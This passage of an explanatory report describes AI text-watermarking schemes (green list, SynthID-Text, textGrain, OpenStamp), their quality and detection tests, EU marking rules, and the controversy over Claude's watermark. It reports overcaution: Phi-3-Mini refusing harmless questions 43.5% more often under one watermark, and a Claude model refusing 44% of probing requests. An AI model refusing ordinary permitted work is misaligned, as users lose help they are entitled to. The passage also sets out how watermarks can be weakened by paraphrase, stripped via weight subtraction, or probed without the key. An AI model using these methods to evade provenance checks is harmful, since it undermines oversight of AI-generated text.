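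The evidence on quality is much better than for the green list. Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Google's Gemini chatbot. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within chance. Raters also compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side, and their ratings showed no significant difference. Thumbs ratings could miss a change limited to a few kinds of question, but they would probably have revealed a general decline.

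### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over keys, but an operator normally keeps one key for a long time. With a fixed key, a given context always produces the same colourings. If A is red and B is green in the first colouring, the first round lowers A's chances every time that context occurs.

Dathathri and colleagues address this problem within a single answer by switching the watermark off whenever the last four tokens have already occurred in that answer. On average, a whole answer is then as likely as it would be without the watermark. This does not help when someone asks the same question twice, and they acknowledge that the answers become more alike.

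At the step with A and B, two unmarked answers would differ 18% of the time. With 30 rounds and a fixed key, they would differ roughly 1% of the time, by a rough calculation. These small chances add up over a long answer, so repeated answers can still diverge, as *MirrorMark* also points out. Aaronson's method, by contrast, repeats itself word for word. An operator could restore variety by remembering contexts across answers and leaving repeated ones unmarked, but this takes more computation and leaves less of a mark to detect.

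A fixed key may also explain why Phi-3-Mini's refusals of harmless questions rose by 43.5% with Aaronson's method in Verma and colleagues' tests, far more than with the green list. The rise is puzzling because the method should not make a model more cautious on average. However, a chat program typically puts the same few tokens just before every answer. If the hash covers only those tokens, every answer starts with the same random numbers, which could favour an opening such as "I'm sorry" across all questions. Repeating the test with many keys would show whether the effect averages out.

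### Where SynthID-Text comes from

Accounts of SynthID-Text's origins differ. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announces a version of it for Claude and places it in a family that goes back to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Anthropic says the members of this family change only the source of the randomness used to pick words. Chen and colleagues write that most detection methods, including SynthID-Text's, "adopt or resemble" the green-list framework. Ceppi and Sanchez credit Kirchenbauer and colleagues with introducing the entire category of watermarks that change how a model samples its tokens. That overlooks Aaronson's lecture, which came two months before the green-list paper.

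Like the green list, the tournament scheme uses a key and the preceding tokens to colour the vocabulary, favours green tokens, and detects the mark by counting them. A single tournament round is a green-list boost with a variable δ. By the formula above, it favours green tokens over red ones by a factor of (2 − G)/(1 − G), where the green list uses a constant e^δ. When only A is green, that factor is 11, or a δ of 2.4. When only B is green, it is 2.1, or a δ of about 0.75. The round therefore boosts green tokens more when they are already likely and less when they are not, which keeps the average unchanged.

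SynthID-Text and Aaronson's method both leave that average unchanged, but the green list does not. All three hash the preceding tokens with a key. Dathathri and colleagues cite both earlier schemes for the hashing and present only the tournament as new. Anthropic's account fits the claims about SynthID-Text's effect on quality, and Chen and colleagues' account fits how it marks and detects text.

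### Recent comparisons and extensions

SynthID-Text's tournament beats Aaronson's simpler method in some tests but not others. Dathathri and colleagues found SynthID-Text easier to detect at equal length, especially in low-entropy text, with little difference when entropy was high. In 2025, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta compared the schemes by having models reword existing text. With ordinary random sampling, Aaronson's method gave the best trade-off between detection and quality. The two results may be compatible, because the Meta tests included settings that make the model's choices more random, where SynthID-Text has less of an advantage. Other schemes improved when the software explored several versions of the text at once, but the extra computing makes this hard to use in a live chatbot.

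Ceppi and Sanchez choose the green list by flipping a weighted coin for each token, rather than shuffling the whole vocabulary. Each token is independently green with probability γ. The size of the list therefore varies slightly, but the z-score formula still holds, and watermarking adds less than 1% to generation time.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, give formulas for calculating δ from a target detection rate. The basic version assumes that the model has enough choice at every step for the green share to reach the maximum given in the first section. They report that this maximum closely matches the shares they observed, but the formula overestimates detection in the original experiments. For 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, δ = 1 and a threshold of z = 4, it predicts that the detector will catch 99.8% of marked texts if the tokens are independent, whereas Kirchenbauer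 and colleagues measured 76.7%. An operator would need to adjust the formula to the entropy of its own model's text.

None of these schemes works for a model that anyone can download, because the user can delete the watermarking code. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) instead builds a green-list boost into the model's final layer. The layer selects one of a fixed set of green lists based on the meaning of the text so far, so a paraphrase tends to get the same list. In tests on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the detector caught at least 99% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

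However, OpenStamp gives up two strengths of the original method. Its detector has to run both the marked and unmarked models and compare how likely each was to write the text, and it has no general formula for its false positive rate. The developer must also keep the unmarked weights secret, since anyone who has both versions can subtract one from the other and recover the mark. Developers therefore cannot use it on models whose original weights are already public.

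## Do the watermarks in today's AI products use this method?

None of the three large deployments that companies have disclosed uses the green-list boost itself. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude use SynthID-Text, the tournament scheme from the previous section. OpenAI uses a newer method called textGrain. Like the green list, it sorts the vocabulary with a key, but it leaves each token's average probability unchanged.

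| Product | Method | Where the mark applies | Who can run the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, since 2024 | SynthID-Text | Google's consumer products | No public access |
| Claude, since August 2026 | A version of SynthID-Text | Worldwide, with no opt-out | Approved organisations |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's coding tool), announced October 2026 | textGrain | The EU by default; optional for API customers anywhere | Approved organisations |

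Google has published the most evidence on quality, mainly the comparison of about 20 million live Gemini answers by Dathathri and colleagues. However, *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that the comparison covered only the distortion-free configuration of SynthID-Text. Mathematically, that configuration should not affect the quality of a single answer, so the equal user ratings mainly confirm that Google's software works as designed. They are not evidence about the other configuration, which changes the model's token probabilities to make the watermark stronger.

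The French company Mistral has also moved away from the green list. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2 December 2026) gives bias as the drawback of the green-list boost and describes a distortion-free design that builds on Aaronson's method. To stop repeated prompts from producing identical answers, the software picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request.

### The EU's marking rule

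Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are adding watermarks because of the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) has required companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and to make sure that software can detect them as artificial. According to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*, the rule exempts very short text.

Companies can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Regulators presume that a company following the Code meets its obligations, but a company can choose another approach, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). About 190 organisations have signed, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Nemecek and colleagues write that the Code accepts watermarking as one marking technique and commits signatories to providing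 detection. The Code sets no common test for how well detection must work, and each company uses its own scheme and keys.

### What Claude's mark can show

Anthropic first disclosed its watermarking plans in a help article on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). The company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region.

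Anthropic says the mark can show only that Claude was probably involved in a text at some point. It can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation. If Claude only corrects the grammar, it may change too few words for the mark to be detectable.

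Finding no mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The passage may be too short, someone may have reworded it, or it may come from another company's model.

Anthropic has since extended the mark to older models, for which the law allows a transition period. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed watermarks for models as old as Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, developers who change the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens may unintentionally make the mark unreliable.

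The detector is still in private preview, so members of the public cannot use it to test a text. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations can apply for access, as can some businesses that must check their own Claude output.

### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), published on 5 October, describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations". Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. Customers who use OpenAI's models in their own software through the API could turn on the watermark immediately for some models. OpenAI also plans to open-source the technology.

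Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe the method. One step works roughly as follows:

1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into blocks.
2. They also select one of several columns. Each column has its own probabilities for the blocks, which average out across the columns to the model's original ones.
3. Every combination of block and column has a random-looking score that depends on the key. The software sets the columns' probabilities so that high-scoring combinations come up as often as the rules allow.
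4. The model draws its next token using the selected column. Tokens in the same block keep their probabilities relative to one another.

The detector rebuilds the blocks, columns and scores, then adds up a function of the scores for the tokens in the text. An entropy budget limits how much of the model's random choice the key can determine.

Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical report, gave a simplified example in an interview with Fan Xiaoli (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose the model is equally likely to describe the weather as "warm" or "cold". Half of the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average across keys stays at 50%. With any one key, the entropy of the choice falls from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, a drop of about 12%.

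A green-list boost of δ = 0.85 would have the same effect here if exactly one of the two words were green. The methods differ when one word is much more likely than the other. If "warm" starts with a 90% probability, that boost moves it to 95% when it is green and 79% when it is red, for an average of 87%. Two textGrain columns could instead give it 95% and 85%, which keeps the average at 90%.

OpenAI tested detection with a target false positive rate of 1%. For text about psychology, the detector found about 80% of marked 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, which leaves less choice of words. In another OpenAI test that Fan reports, replacing 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. On several benchmarks, the watermark did not meaningfully reduce the performance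 of OpenAI's Astra model.

OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that the launch documents gave no figures. Mistral reports that its own method beats both textGrain and SynthID-Text, detecting 91–95% of marked 256-token texts at a false positive rate of 0.1% when the methods were set to reduce the variety of answers by the same amount. Because each company was testing its own method against competitors, we can't tell from these results which is best.

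Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee found a theoretical weakness in textGrain. Suppose that at each step, all tokens except the most likely one have a small combined probability Δ. With a fixed number of columns, the length of unedited text needed for detection grows as 1/Δ² for textGrain, but only as 1/Δ for Aaronson's method. A better detector can't remove this difference, but using more columns can reduce it. The result doesn't show which method works better on a typical 400-token answer, because it only describes how the required length grows as Δ shrinks.

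### An outside test of SynthID-Text

Nemecek and colleagues could not switch the watermark off in Gemini or Claude, so they tested the distortion-free configuration of Google's open-source version on two smaller models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated one marked and one unmarked answer from the same random seed, plus another unmarked answer from a different seed to measure how much ordinary randomness changes the text. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

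Before the test, they decided what would count as equivalent: a difference of up to 5% in perplexity, a win rate between 45% and 55% when another model compared the answers, and a difference of up to five percentage points in code correctness.

| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity, prose | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Win rate of marked prose | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Correct code, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
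| Correct code, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Prose detected, 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Prose detected, 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUC, full-length prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUC, code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Prose quality stayed within the preset limits on both models. On Llama, changing the seed altered perplexity by 1.5%, more than the watermark did. Code correctness rose by 0.4 points on Gemma, well within the range of chance variation, and fell by 3.1 points on Llama. The Llama drop is probably real, since its confidence interval excludes zero. That interval also extends just past five points, so the test does not establish equivalence on Llama.

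Detection was much weaker, even though the threshold allowed a false positive rate of 1%. It was close to guessing for code, where 25% to 31% of the samples were identical with and without the watermark. Most code samples were also short.

The prose figures are lower than the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured in 2023, but the tests differ too much to compare the results directly. Nemecek and colleagues used chat models and a distortion-free watermark, both of which tend to weaken the watermark's signal.

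The newer figures also use a looser threshold, which makes them look better than they would under the 2023 rule of z = 4. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 39% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1% would catch only about 3% at z = 4.

Results for SynthID-Text also vary widely. Chen and colleagues had a higher detection rate than Nemecek and colleagues, on another Llama model, with shorter texts and a much stricter threshold. Part of the gap may be because Nemecek and colleagues used a detector that simply averages the scores, rather than the trained detector that Google's code also includes. OpenAI's figures of 80% and 95% for textGrain come from different models and a single subject, so they don't show that textGrain is stronger either.

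None of these results measures detection in Gemini or Claude. Those products run other models and may use a different watermark strength or a better detector. They may also leave tokens below some entropy cutoff unmarked. Anthropic says it does not apply the mark where an exact output is required. This could mean that it uses such a cutoff, or only that a watermark cannot change a choice that is already certain.

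### Looking for Claude's mark without the key

With a fixed key, the green-list watermark and SynthID-Text each favour the same tokens whenever the same context recurs. An outsider can therefore test for either watermark by asking a model to make the same choice many times after different contexts and checking whether its preferences change. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, ETH Zurich's SRI Lab reports that a test for green-list watermarks reliably detected SynthID-Text on a model the lab had watermarked itself.

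In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran a published test of this kind on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. None of the ten versions of the test found a watermark, though one was uninformative because the model nearly always made the same choice.

The test could have failed even if the watermark was present. SynthID-Text leaves repeated contexts unmarked, and the test puts the context in the prompt. If the software counts the prompt as text already seen, it turns the watermark off in the part being tested. Desyatirikov showed on an open model that this small change in what counts as repeated makes the test fail while the watermark remains active elsewhere. It is not known whether Claude's software works this way.

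In a redesigned test, the model had to write out the context itself. Fable's probability of choosing a particular word then varied by 57 percentage points between contexts, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. The main statistical test found a significant effect, but Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused more often in some contexts than in others. This broke a rule that Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the formal result was inconclusive.

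Later tests gave mixed evidence. After Anthropic added the mark to the two comparison models, one of them developed a shift of the same size and pattern, with no refusals. However, an unmarked version of the open model Qwen3-8B varied by 59 points in a similar test, so a watermark is not the only possible cause. The change in the Claude model still seems the stronger evidence, because a natural preference would have existed before Anthropic added the mark.

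### The dispute over Claude's watermark

Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 caused an immediate backlash. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of users cancelling their subscriptions. A tool advertised as removing the watermark received more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

Many users feared the watermark would make Claude's writing and code worse. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that a writing tool should not give up even "an iota of clarity" to show where text came from. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, agrees that ordinary users would notice no loss, because a model nearly always has many equally good answers available.

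The evidence from open models mostly supports Anthropic on prose. Besides Nemecek and colleagues' results, Goedecke's *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* describes an informal online quiz in which readers could not tell which of three answers from an open Qwen model carried a SynthID-Text watermark. For code, the 3-point drop on Llama gives the worry some basis, but it is much less than the severe damage some users expected. Checking Claude itself would require watermarked and unwatermarked answers from the same model, which Anthropic has not released.

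Other users suspected that the watermark secretly identifies them. Anthropic says that neither the mark nor its key contains information about a user, organisation or chat. The published SynthID-Text method does not encode such information. But even without it, a company could identify a customer by giving each one a different key and later checking which key matches a text. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no outside experiment can rule this out.

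That claim may be slightly too strong. If a test like Desyatirikov's becomes reliable, two customers could compare which words the watermark makes more likely in the same contexts, and a consistent difference would suggest that they have different keys. Matching results would rule out different keys only for the accounts they compared.

Anthropic says the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. Anyone can already check this by inspecting the text and the token count, and Nemecek and colleagues report that the results so far are consistent with the claim.

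Critics also disagreed about whether the mark was too easy to remove or impossible to escape. Anthropic says that it should survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, which fits the tests on open models. Only organisations with access to the detector can test how much editing Claude's mark survives in practice.
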